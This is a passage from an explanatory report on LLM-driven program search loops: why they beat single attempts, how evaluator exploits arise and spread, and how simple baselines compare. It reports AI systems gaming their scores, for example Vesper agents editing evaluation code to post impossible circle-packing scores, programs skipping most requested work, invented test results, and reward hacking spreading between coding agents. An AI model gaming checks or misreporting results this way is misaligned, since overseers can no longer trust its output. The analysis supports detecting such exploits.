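The language model wrote the false statements, but they had an effect because the harness treated the model's text as evidence that a tool had run. If the harness itself records each tool call in a file the agent cannot edit, an invented test result has no matching entry.

### Constraints that nobody stated

The released code suggests that the model was not told the time limit was fixed. If so, the time-limit edit belongs in this section. A nuclear fusion experiment is a clearer example, although its controller was trained by reinforcement learning rather than by evolving programs.

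A tokamak is a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control the coils and rewarded it for keeping the plasma under control. On the real machine, the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did this partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists saw the danger and asked the team not to use that strategy again. The team retrained the network without those coils, and the new controller worked without the strain.

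Nobody had told the network to protect the machine, because a human engineer would not have needed the instruction. The reward had measured the plasma correctly, so a more accurate measurement would not have solved the problem.

### A case that fits three descriptions

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a test in which reinforcement learning controls a small army in the computer game StarCraft II. In early experiments the evaluator rewarded agents for winning, and the rewards rose as the researchers had hoped. When the researchers watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's built-in AI then took over and won the battles for them.

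This case could be an evaluator flaw, because the agents received credit for victories that the game's built-in AI had won. It could also be an unstated constraint, because nobody had told the agents to stay inside the area, or a harness fault, because the software connecting the agents to the game handed over control when it should not have. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could not take over. *AI Finds A Way* classifies the case by that repair, and says it would have used a different category if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving the area.

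The ambiguity affects where people look for a fix. Changing the boundary would make the takeover impossible, while a penalty would only make it less rewarding. When both fixes are available, removing the opportunity is usually safer, because a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

### Surprises that held up

A valid discovery and an exploit can look alike at first, because both may produce a score that had seemed unattainable. In the following cases, people confirmed the result with a check that was not part of the score.

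FunSearch's progress on cap sets depended on a pattern that its builders noticed in the code. The task was to construct large admissible sets, which mathematicians use as building blocks for cap sets in many dimensions. The model wrote a function that gave each possible vector a priority, the harness built a set by following those priorities, and the evaluator checked that the set was valid and measured its size. While reading a high-scoring function, the researchers noticed that it used each position only through its remainder after division by 4, and compared only entries whose positions had the same remainder. Cycling the entries within each group of positions that shared a remainder therefore left the priority unchanged.

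The researchers noticed the symmetry in the program, which the model had not pointed out, but it did not guarantee that the set the program produced was also symmetric. They tested the set directly and found that it was. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, a much smaller search space, and soon found far larger ones. The result was the biggest improvement in the lower bound for cap sets in 20 years.

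AlphaEvolve's work on Kakeya sets involved a longer chain of checks. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues studied the version in which coordinates are remainders after division by a prime $p$, so that three-dimensional space has exactly $p^3$ points. They used generalizer mode, with a score that averaged the relative sizes of a candidate's sets over many large primes. For primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

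$$\tfrac14 p^3+\tfrac78 p^2-\tfrac18$$

points. For $p=5$, that is 53 of the 125 points. The improvement is small, because the best earlier construction had the same two leading terms and only a less precise remainder.

Good scores on a finite list of primes do not prove a formula for infinitely many, so the team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the set's size and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

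Most of this chain failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The four-dimensional set closely resembles a published construction, although nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper. The result is correct and new in its details, but the underlying idea was mostly known.

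A discovery can easily look like a bug, as a case from before language models shows. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts and calculated what each would produce. Whenever a setup gave a useful result, the program added it to its toolbox as a new part, much as a modern search loop draws parents from an archive. The program scored setups by testing for a particular kind of entanglement, a quantum link between photons.

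Krenn let the program use two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Roughly, this means the photons in a pair always match, and can match in three ways, like two coloured balls that are both red, both green or both blue. He expected at most $3\times3=9$ dimensions from the two pairs together, but a week later the program had found a setup with 10.

After several days of discussion with his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn understood why. The setup made it impossible to tell which crystal had produced the photons, and this uncertainty provided the extra possibility. The program had reinvented a technique, unknown to Krenn, that Leonard Mandel's group had demonstrated in the early 1990s, and had applied it to more complex systems. Krenn and his colleagues could then extend the idea by hand, which would hardly have been possible if the tenth dimension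 had been a simulator error. Their later analysis connected such experiments to graph theory, and several laboratories have since observed some of the predicted effects.

### Why anecdotes cannot give rates

These cases establish that certain things can happen and, at their best, explain how. They do not show how often they happen. Suppose that researchers carry out $N$ runs and a share $p$ of them produce an exploit. People notice a share $d$ of those exploits, and a share $s$ of the ones they notice end up in a collection. The expected number of collected exploits is then

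$$A = N\,p\,d\,s .$$

A reader of the collection sees only $A$. Suppose it contains 20 exploits, and $d$ and $s$ are both one half, so about 80 exploits actually occurred. That would be about 8% of 1,000 runs, but only 0.008% of a million. Nobody knows how many runs there were, and $d$ and $s$ are just as uncertain.

Some biases also make a case more likely to be reported, while others make it less likely. A boat that circles a lagoon collecting points makes a better story than a function that returns the wrong data type, so vivid cases are more likely to be included in a collection. Exploits that nobody notices cannot be included, and those may be the most harmful. Companies may prefer not to publish embarrassing failures, while safety researchers have a reason to look for them. *AI Finds A Way* calls its anecdotes curated and says that it does not try to list every publicised example.

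Comparing systems by their number of anecdotes is equally unsafe, because a system whose builders publish neither code nor failures will appear to have fewer problems than one whose builders publish either. FunSearch has a long list of known exploits partly because Novikov was willing to list them, and an outsider found the flaw in the AI CUDA Engineer because Sakana had released its kernels.

The collections are stronger evidence about whether a problem is confined to one method than about how often it occurs. A six-legged robot trained by an evolutionary algorithm learned to move upside down without using its feet. Years later, a simulated humanoid trained by a different algorithm fell over and slid along on its hips. When separate teams with different methods get such similar results, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one program. To estimate how often a problem occurs, researchers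 have to fix the tasks in advance, count every run, and test the results on something the search loop could not optimise against, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does for thousands of agent runs.

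## Why does the loop produce results the model rarely gives in one try?

A search loop gives a model many attempts at a problem, which makes a rare success likely. It also lets the model build on its best attempts, which can lead to programs it would almost never write in one try. The same process makes evaluator exploits more likely, because the loop keeps whatever scores well.

### Many attempts

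Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happens in the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 0.1% chance of success in one attempt, a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 and a 95% chance in 3,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked this calculation against records of small open models repeatedly attempting 128 competition mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the calculation predicts.

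A successful attempt is useful only if someone can identify it. Without an answer key, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, at each of 500 problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most frequent answer was correct for only 45%. In a search loop, an evaluator scores every candidate and can pick out the rare good one, so extra attempts keep helping after they have stopped helping a majority vote.

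The formula overestimates the success rate when it uses one value of $p$ for problems of very different difficulty. If a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and never solves another, its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 65% of such problems. The true figure is 45%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Benchmark averages rise slowly with more attempts for a similar reason. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a few very hard problems hold the average down, even though each problem individually follows the formula.

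Attempts at a single problem can also fail together. Bay and Yearick looked for this by comparing five separate sessions of the same model. They estimated the correlation within a problem at about 0.0007, where 0 means the attempts are independent and 1 means a session's attempts either all succeed or all fail. Treating attempts as independent is therefore a good approximation when the model and prompt stay fixed.

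The loop does not protect against a bad prompt or starting program, which lowers $p$ for every attempt. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) encountered this in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, on a problem that asks for a set of whole numbers with many more distinct differences than distinct sums. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, but the best known sets contain far larger ones. Every method they tried stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A run with a different model, no starting program and a hint about the size of the numbers reached 99%.

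Attempts in a search loop depend on each other by design, because each prompt contains programs from earlier cycles. The formula applies only to repeated independent sampling, so the loop can do much better or worse than the formula predicts.

### Keeping partial progress

Suppose that a good program needs five improvements and the model gets each one right 5% of the time. A one-shot attempt has to get all five right at once, which happens with probability

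$$0.05^5=\frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000}.$$

On average, the model would need 3.2 million attempts. Now suppose that the evaluator gives a higher score for each improvement and the archive keeps the improved program. The model needs 20 attempts on average to find the first improvement, another 20 to find the second, and so on, which adds up to

$$\frac{5}{0.05}=100.$$

With the loop, the model needs far fewer attempts because it never has to repeat an improvement that has already worked. The loop does not make the model better at any single improvement.

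This calculation assumes that every improvement raises the score by itself, that later edits don't undo earlier ones, and that the chance of success stays at 5%, although in practice improvements usually get harder to find. It also assumes that the harness picks the improved program as the next parent. If 30% of cycles start from an older program and contribute nothing, the average rises from 100 attempts to about 143. If one attempt can supply any of the missing improvements, in any order, the average falls from 100 to about 45.

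The assumption most likely to fail is that partial progress raises the score. If two of the five improvements raise the score only when they appear together, the model has to produce both in one attempt, which takes 400 attempts on average. The other three take 60, for a total of 460. If the score stays at zero until all five are in place, a program with four improvements scores the same as a program with none, so selection cannot favour it and the average number of attempts is again in the millions.

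A useful change can lower the score at first, in which case it survives only if the harness sometimes picks lower-scoring parents. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of search loops in computer systems research, recommends smooth scoring functions to make step-by-step progress possible. However, a program may be able to earn partial credit without ever finishing the task.

An attempt in a loop also uses more tokens than an independent one, because its prompt contains earlier programs as well as the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured 600 search runs and found that a candidate from the loop used 5.7 times as many tokens on average as an independent one. At that ratio, the 100 attempts in the example would use as many tokens as 570 independent ones, which is still a tiny fraction of 3.2 million.

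The advantage disappears when the steps are easy. Let $q$ be the chance of getting each of $k$ steps right, and let one attempt in the loop cost as much as $c$ independent attempts. The loop costs $ck/q$ on average and independent sampling costs $1/q^k$, so the loop is cheaper only if

$$ck<\frac{1}{q^{\,k-1}} .$$

With five steps and $c=5.7$, this requires $q$ to be below about 43%. If the model gets each step right half the time, starting from scratch on every attempt would work better.

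### What stored progress adds in practice

Beck and colleagues tested a loop that does little more than keep the best program found so far. In each round of their method, Hill Sampling, the model proposes a batch of edits to that program. If the best new candidate scores at least as well, it replaces the program for the next round. They compared Hill Sampling with repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program, and gave both methods the same number of model calls.

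On the 26-circle packing problem, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. The best total was 2.635983, after 14 rounds of 512 calls each. Hill Sampling also did best on Paul Erdős's problem about the overlap between a function and shifted copies of its complement, although repeated sampling came close on average. Hill Sampling gave no improvement on the finite-sets problem, where every method was stuck. Each method had only three runs, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

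The team also tried richer archives on the Erdős problem, such as ones that kept several top programs or added random or dissimilar ones, but none gave a significant advantage. Keeping one good program seems to have provided most of the benefit for that problem.

At equal token cost, Oved and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent benefit. They ran three evolutionary methods, including OpenEvolve, on five tasks with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and compared them with 8,000 independent programs for each task. Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and fell slightly behind in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The researchers attribute this larger lead to a long path of improvement, on which editing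 a good program keeps producing better ones.

That explanation fits the five-step example, but the length of the path also seems to depend on the model. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, evolution led by at most 5% with gpt-5-mini but by 53% to 59% with Google's gemini-2.5-flash. The main comparison also stopped at a budget where evolution was still improving and independent sampling had nearly levelled off, so longer runs might favour evolution more.

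Comparing methods by number of candidates rather than tokens tends to favour the loop. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) made this kind of comparison for programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run, prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. This pattern still supports the argument about stored progress, but the gap would probably shrink if all the methods used the same number of tokens.

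A loop can also store a poor solution, as OpenEvolve probably did when it settled on the grid of equal circles. Starting several independent runs helps, because if each run escapes a poor layout with probability $r$, at least one of $m$ runs escapes with probability $1-(1-r)^m$. This is repeated sampling again, with whole runs as the samples. *Evolution or Illusion?*, by the same IBM team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that the best split between more runs and longer runs depends on the task, the method and the total budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

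### The same arithmetic for exploits

Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every sound solution. The probability that a run of 1,000 candidates contains at least one is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63 .$$

Because the exploit outscores everything else, the run has a 63% chance of ending with an exploit ranked first, even though nearly all its candidates could be sound. If the run contained only one exploit, someone who inspected 50 candidates at random would have a 95% chance of missing it.

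Selecting the highest score makes this problem worse than it would be with a pass-or-fail test. Suppose that 9% of a model's attempts are correct, 1% are wrong but pass the test, and the rest fail. If the user stops at the first attempt that passes, that attempt is correct 90% of the time, however many attempts the user allows. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that, for code checked by unit tests, more attempts cannot make the tests more reliable. If a loop instead keeps searching for the highest score, and the wrong 1% outscore the correct 9%, the chance that the final result is wrong approaches 100% as the budget grows.

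The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an example, but Oved and colleagues' results on PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to a language model, suggest a similar rate. In 22 of 120 runs, each with 200 iterations, the top-scoring program skipped most of the work, in some cases by serving only 2% of the requests. If exploits arise independently and always score highest, about 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit. A separate check excluded these programs from the study's comparisons.

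On transaction scheduling, where a program has to put 300 database transactions in order, only 3 of 120 runs ended with an exploit. The same calculation gives a rate of about 1 exploit per 7,900 candidates. Even that low rate matters when researchers run a method forty times and report the best score, because the chance that at least one run ends with an exploit is about 64%. For two of the three methods, the best score did come from an exploit. One of these exploits scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions and made its method appear to beat independent sampling by a factor of five. After the researchers removed it, the method's lead was 2%.

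Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem had no exploits in 120 runs each. Their evaluators checked the output itself, so a program could not score well with an incomplete or illegal answer.

### How an exploit spreads

An exploit at the top of the archive also becomes a favoured parent. With the settings Ishibashi and colleagues used, the top fifth of a full island is a single program, so an exploit in first place would be the parent in 70% of that island's cycles. Its children often keep the flaw, because an edit usually changes only part of a program. If four in five children keep it, 56% of the island's new candidates are exploits, even before any of those children become parents.

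With five islands in a ring, the exploit can spread to two more islands in the first migration and to the remaining two in the second. Islands therefore give little protection against an exploit that outscores the other programs on every island it reaches.

Oved and colleagues measured this kind of spread. In their worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the score it produced. The model may have invented the exploit only once, and the other programs could have inherited it. A high share of exploits in a run therefore does not show that the model often invents new ones.

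A search can fail to keep a sound result. In the cache-eviction search by Poudel and colleagues, a program that rewrote locked code appeared at iteration 1,264. The sound result they eventually reported came from iteration 1,073, and the search had not kept it.

Exploits may also spread as ideas. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), stronger models picked up reward hacking from small models that had learned to exploit evaluators during training. The behaviour spread through code, shared memory and written plans. The experiments used teams of coding agents, not evolutionary search, but a search loop also shows the model its highest-scoring programs and asks for something better. The model could copy an exploit from the prompt even when it writes new code.

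A detector can bar the exploits it catches from becoming parents, so that the loop doesn't build on them. If each exploit arises independently, a detector that catches nine in ten would reduce the 63% chance in the earlier example to about 10%. But the loop still favours any exploit the detector misses, and that exploit's descendants may be hard to detect for the same reason.

### The Vesper experiment

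Ishibashi and colleagues tested such a detector in May 2026. They ran Vesper, their harness built around coding agents, on the 26-circle packing problem and compared it with OpenEvolve. Each condition had two runs of up to 40 million tokens each. They used two OpenAI models, the expensive gpt-5.2-codex and the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and also ran OpenEvolve with its default, gpt-5.2.

The experiments tested Vesper with and without each of two parts: the exploit detector, a second agent that always used gpt-5.1-codex-mini, and a database in which agents could look up earlier attempts. The table gives the better score of the two runs and averages for everything else.

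| Harness and model | Detector | Database | Best valid score | Candidates per run | Cost per run | Flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | On | On | 2.63110 | 568 | $391 | 16.6% |
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | On | Off | 2.63599 | 338 | $391 | 7.8% |
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | Off | On | 2.63599 | 742 | $391 | – |
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | Off | Off | 2.63599 | 452 | $391 | – |
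| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | On | On | 2.61232 | 87 | $42 | 0% |
| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | On | Off | 2.62721 | 101 | $42 | 0% |
| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Off | On | 2.63598 | 90 | $42 | – |
| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Off | Off | 2.63586 | 110 | $42 | – |
| OpenEvolve, gpt-5.2 | – | – | 2.41852 | 1,671 | $107 | – |
| OpenEvolve, gpt-5.2-codex | – | – | 2.54142 | 1,510 | $245 | – |
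| OpenEvolve, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | – | – | 2.48092 | 1,487 | $27 | – |

With the same model and token budget, Vesper beat OpenEvolve by a wide margin while producing far fewer candidates. Without the detector or database, Vesper used about 90,000 tokens on each gpt-5.2-codex candidate, while OpenEvolve used 26,500. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget produces better results when it is used on a few carefully developed candidates rather than many quick ones.

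One explanation is that the loop stores progress. Vesper's agents can repair a program before submitting it, so they can keep working on a half-working program within the session even if it would score too low to stay in the archive. Each session therefore contains its own small search loop.

The experiment cannot isolate this cause because the two harnesses differ in several ways. Reaching these scores also doesn't require agents. Beck and colleagues reached 2.635983 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that returned one edit per call. They used 7,168 calls, several times as many as OpenEvolve made here, but their result suggests that OpenEvolve's settings may have contributed to its low scores. The highest total they could verify with no overlap between circles was also 2.635983, to six decimal places. Vesper's 2.63599 is slightly higher, so its evaluator may have allowed a tiny overlap.

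The agents' tokens also cost more, so the researchers gave OpenEvolve a larger budget of 146 million tokens, about $392. It produced 4,239 candidates and levelled off at 2.502. The quoted prices imply that this run used gpt-5.2 and not gpt-5.2-codex, which had already reached 2.54142 in OpenEvolve for $245. The extra run therefore shows that OpenEvolve with its default model still did poorly on a larger budget, but it does not compare the two harnesses at equal cost with the same model.

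With the detector off, gpt-5.2-codex runs in Vesper produced scores above $10^{10}$. Simple geometry shows that these are impossible. The areas of the circles add up to at most 1, the area of the square, so $\sum r_i^2\le 1/\pi$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i\ \le\ \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\approx 2.88 .$$

The researchers removed every score above 3 from the unchecked runs before reporting the best valid result. Even without a second agent, these exploits would not have won if the same limit had been in a part of the evaluator that the agents could not edit, though the limit would not have caught a false score of 2.7.

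According to the paper's text, the detector improved gpt-5.2-codex's results, but the paper's table does not support this. The best valid score was lower with the detector than without it when the database was on, and equal when the database was off. The text also gives 29 exploits among 352 candidates (8.2%), while the table gives averages of 26 and 338 (7.8%).

The unchecked runs found excellent packings despite the exploits. They may have found them before the exploits appeared, or the exploits may not have taken over every island; the final scores do not show which. The detector was still useful for picking a final result, because an unfiltered run would have returned an impossible score as its best.

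For gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the best scores were lower with the detector on. Chance variation between two runs could explain this at least as well as the reason Ishibashi and colleagues give, which is that the detector used tokens and left fewer for new candidates. The detector reduced the number of candidates only from 90 to 87 with the database on, and from 110 to 101 with it off.

### Do stronger models exploit more?

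Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, so detection matters more for them. Their detector flagged about 236 of about 1,800 candidates from gpt-5.2-codex and none of about 376 from gpt-5.1-codex-mini. At a rate of 7.8%, the smaller model would have had about 29 flagged candidates. Chance would hardly explain zero if the candidates were independent, but they can inherit flaws from earlier candidates, which makes them less independent than the count suggests.

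The exact rates depend on a weak detector. It may have missed subtle exploits or flagged unusual code that was sound, and the model used as the detector was the same one it cleared completely. In the unchecked runs, where the scores don't depend on the detector, gpt-5.2-codex reached impossible scores, while none of about 400 candidates from gpt-5.1-codex-mini scored above 2.63598. This suggests that the difference in gross exploits between these two models on this task is probably real.

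The model's strength may not have been the whole cause. The same gpt-5.2-codex produced about 3,000 candidates in OpenEvolve, and none scored above 3. In OpenEvolve it returned code in one reply, whereas Vesper's agents could also edit the evaluation code. *Let the Barbarians In* likewise reports more frequent and subtler exploits when models may rewrite whole files than when they return limited edits. In the Vesper study, gross exploits appeared only when the stronger model also had broad access.

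The flagged share also varied within Vesper, from 7.8% without the database to 16.6% with it. The database might have let agents learn tricks from earlier attempts that the detector missed, but two runs per condition are too few to show that it caused the increase. Either way, a single exploit rate for gpt-5.2-codex would be misleading.

Other measurements from inside search loops are scarce and inconclusive. Oved and colleagues repeated their systems tasks with gemini-2.5-flash and found no transaction-scheduling exploits among 118 winning programs, compared with 3 among 120 for gpt-5-mini. On Cloudcast, three winning programs from gemini-2.5-flash misreported their price, compared with two from gpt-5-mini. These counts are too small to rank the two models or establish a trend with capability.

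Several studies outside search loops suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested as coding agents did well on visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on hidden tests. Similarly, Stroebl and colleagues found in 2024 that weaker models more often wrote code that passed a limited set of tests but failed a fuller one. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates did not follow the order of model capability. They ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9%.

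Training may matter more than strength. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports a rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on a tool-use benchmark and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with extra reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one model family and does not infer a general effect of scale.

The conflicting results may partly reflect different definitions. *SpecBench* and Stroebl et al. count code that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones, which includes ordinary mistakes, and weaker models make more of those. Vesper's detector looked for programs that exploited the scoring. A stronger model could plausibly make fewer mistakes and still be better at getting around the evaluator.

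Circle packing may also favour exploits late in a run. Once a search has reached about 2.6359, almost no legitimate improvement is left, but the loop still rewards higher scores. A stronger model reaches that score sooner, so more of its run takes place where an exploit is nearly the only way to raise the score. If this explanation is right, the flagged candidates in the gpt-5.2-codex runs should cluster after the score levels off. The order of candidates in the logs would show whether they do.

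## How much of a result is due to the model, the search or the people who set the problem?

When researchers give simpler methods the same model, prompt and budget as an elaborate search loop, the loop loses much of its apparent advantage. How people formulate a problem can matter more than which loop they choose. On some harder problems, though, removing evolution or using a smaller model makes the results worse. These contributions also depend on one another, so credit can rarely be divided into fixed shares.

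### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's open-source pipeline, with two much simpler methods, first on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The goal in each problem is to find an object, such as a packing or a function, whose score gives a bound on the best possible value.

In independent sampling, the model gets the same prompt every time and writes a complete program, and the researchers keep the best result. Conditioned sampling works in generations of 20 programs. After the first generation, each prompt also contains three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation, along with the bounds they found. After ten generations, the method starts over. Neither baseline uses scores to decide which programs go into the prompt.

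All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same minimal prompts and $20 of model use per problem. The baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve could also call two cheaper versions. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations per problem. The researchers tuned some of its settings because it was not competitive with the baselines on the defaults. Robert Lange, one of its developers, also helped with the runs. Its results are therefore unlikely to be due to misuse of the pipeline.

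| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve (for reference) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
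| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 of the 9 problems and AlphaEvolve on 2. Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6 and AlphaEvolve on 4. ShinkaEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 3. Gideoni, Tang and colleagues (2025) counted 7 problems instead of 6 for conditioned sampling against ShinkaEvolve in an earlier workshop paper, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, so the exact totals are not very stable.

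The second test used ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a data set. It compared conditioned and independent sampling with AIDE, a pipeline built for this kind of competition, which selects programs by score and keeps a record of all its earlier ones. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Pro and one graphics card, and had 24 hours per competition. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE on 6 of the 10 competitions, and independent sampling on 2. AIDE and conditioned sampling would each have won five medals, and independent sampling three.

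The Kaggle baselines were less simple than the mathematical ones. Newly written programs almost never ran, because the data had quirks that the competition descriptions did not mention. Gideoni and colleagues therefore let the model repair each program, using error messages as feedback, until it worked, so even the "independent" programs went through a small loop.

Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of practical methods for hard optimisation problems. Each method wrote only 50 programs per task, which gives a loop little opportunity to build on its progress. The researchers suggest that ShinkaEvolve may also lose efficiency by editing programs instead of rewriting them, or may follow one unpromising line of development for too long.

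### How far the comparison goes

Conditioned sampling is a simple search loop. The harness shows the model three randomly chosen earlier programs with their bounds, and the model can imitate the best one. The harness also excludes programs that crash, which is a weak form of selection. The results therefore suggest only that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery added little at this budget, not that search added little.

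Comparing the two baselines shows more clearly what feeding programs back to the model contributes. Conditioned sampling beat independent sampling on four of the mathematical problems, tied on three and lost on two. It also did better in seven of ten Kaggle competitions. This suggests that showing the model earlier programs helps modestly, even without selecting them by score.

Four of the nine problems could not distinguish the methods. On the uncertainty inequality and the distance ratio, every method found essentially the same bound. On the sums and differences of sets, all three $20 methods fell at least about 3% short of AlphaEvolve, and on the kissing number they fell more than a quarter short. Independent sampling, the simplest baseline, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on all four of these problems but lost to it on the other five. Conditioned sampling lost to ShinkaEvolve on three of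 those five. This grouping was chosen after the results were known, and it sets aside two problems on which independent sampling did better, but it makes the baseline look less competitive than "4 of 9" does.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. They could estimate the baselines' luck by resampling the programs they had collected. If $c$ out of $n$ independent programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the probability that a random selection of $k$ programs contains at least one of them is

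$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one program in 2,000 matches, for example, a budget of 1,000 programs would find a match half the time. A single ShinkaEvolve run doesn't allow such an estimate. Its circle-packing score of 2.63598 may have been lucky, since only one run in three reached that score in a separate test with the minimal prompt. ShinkaEvolve may equally have been unlucky on other problems.

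Conditioned sampling matched AlphaEvolve on four problems for $20 each. This is impressive, because AlphaEvolve's budget, though unknown, was probably much larger, and its users supplied more expert knowledge. Where AlphaEvolve did better, it is unclear from this comparison whether the reason was its budget, the expert knowledge, the models or the loop.

Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. They point to later work on formal proofs, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. That result is encouraging for simple methods, but it comes from a different task. The earlier finding by Oved and colleagues is a reason for caution about mathematical constructions, where evolution was still improving when independent sampling had nearly levelled off.

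### The uncertainty inequality

The strongest evidence for the importance of problem formulation comes from one of the problems on which all the methods tied. Let $f$ be a function whose graph is symmetric about zero, and let $\hat f$ be its Fourier transform, which describes $f$ as a mixture of frequencies. Define $A(f)$ as the smallest distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. If $f(0)$ and $\hat f(0)$ are not positive, then $A(f)$ and $A(\hat f)$ cannot both be very small. The problem asks for the largest constant $C$ such that

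$$A(f)\,A(\hat f)\ \ge\ C$$

for every such function. Any particular function gives an upper bound on $C$, so the aim is to find one that makes the product small.

Searching over all functions is impractical, so in 2017 three mathematicians, Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger, considered functions of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n\,H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right)e^{-\pi x^2},$$

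where the $H_{4n}$ are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, and the $\alpha_n$ are numbers to choose. Functions of this form equal their own Fourier transforms, so the product is simply $A(f)^2$. The mathematicians reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines.

The tie is unsurprising because the search is over only two numbers. There are four coefficients, but requiring $f(0)=0$ fixes one, and multiplying $f$ by a positive number does not change where it is negative, which removes another. The value 0.3521 is very probably close to the best that this family allows.

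Gideoni and colleagues then made two changes to the formulation. They allowed eight coefficients instead of four, which leaves six numbers to choose. They also rescaled the polynomials so that the coefficient of the highest power was 1. Without rescaling, that coefficient would be $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, for the largest polynomial, which causes rounding errors. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

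AlphaEvolve had improved the bound by 0.0002. The reformulation improved it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much, and the choice of search method made no visible difference. If $S$ is the original family and $S'$ is the larger one that contains it, then

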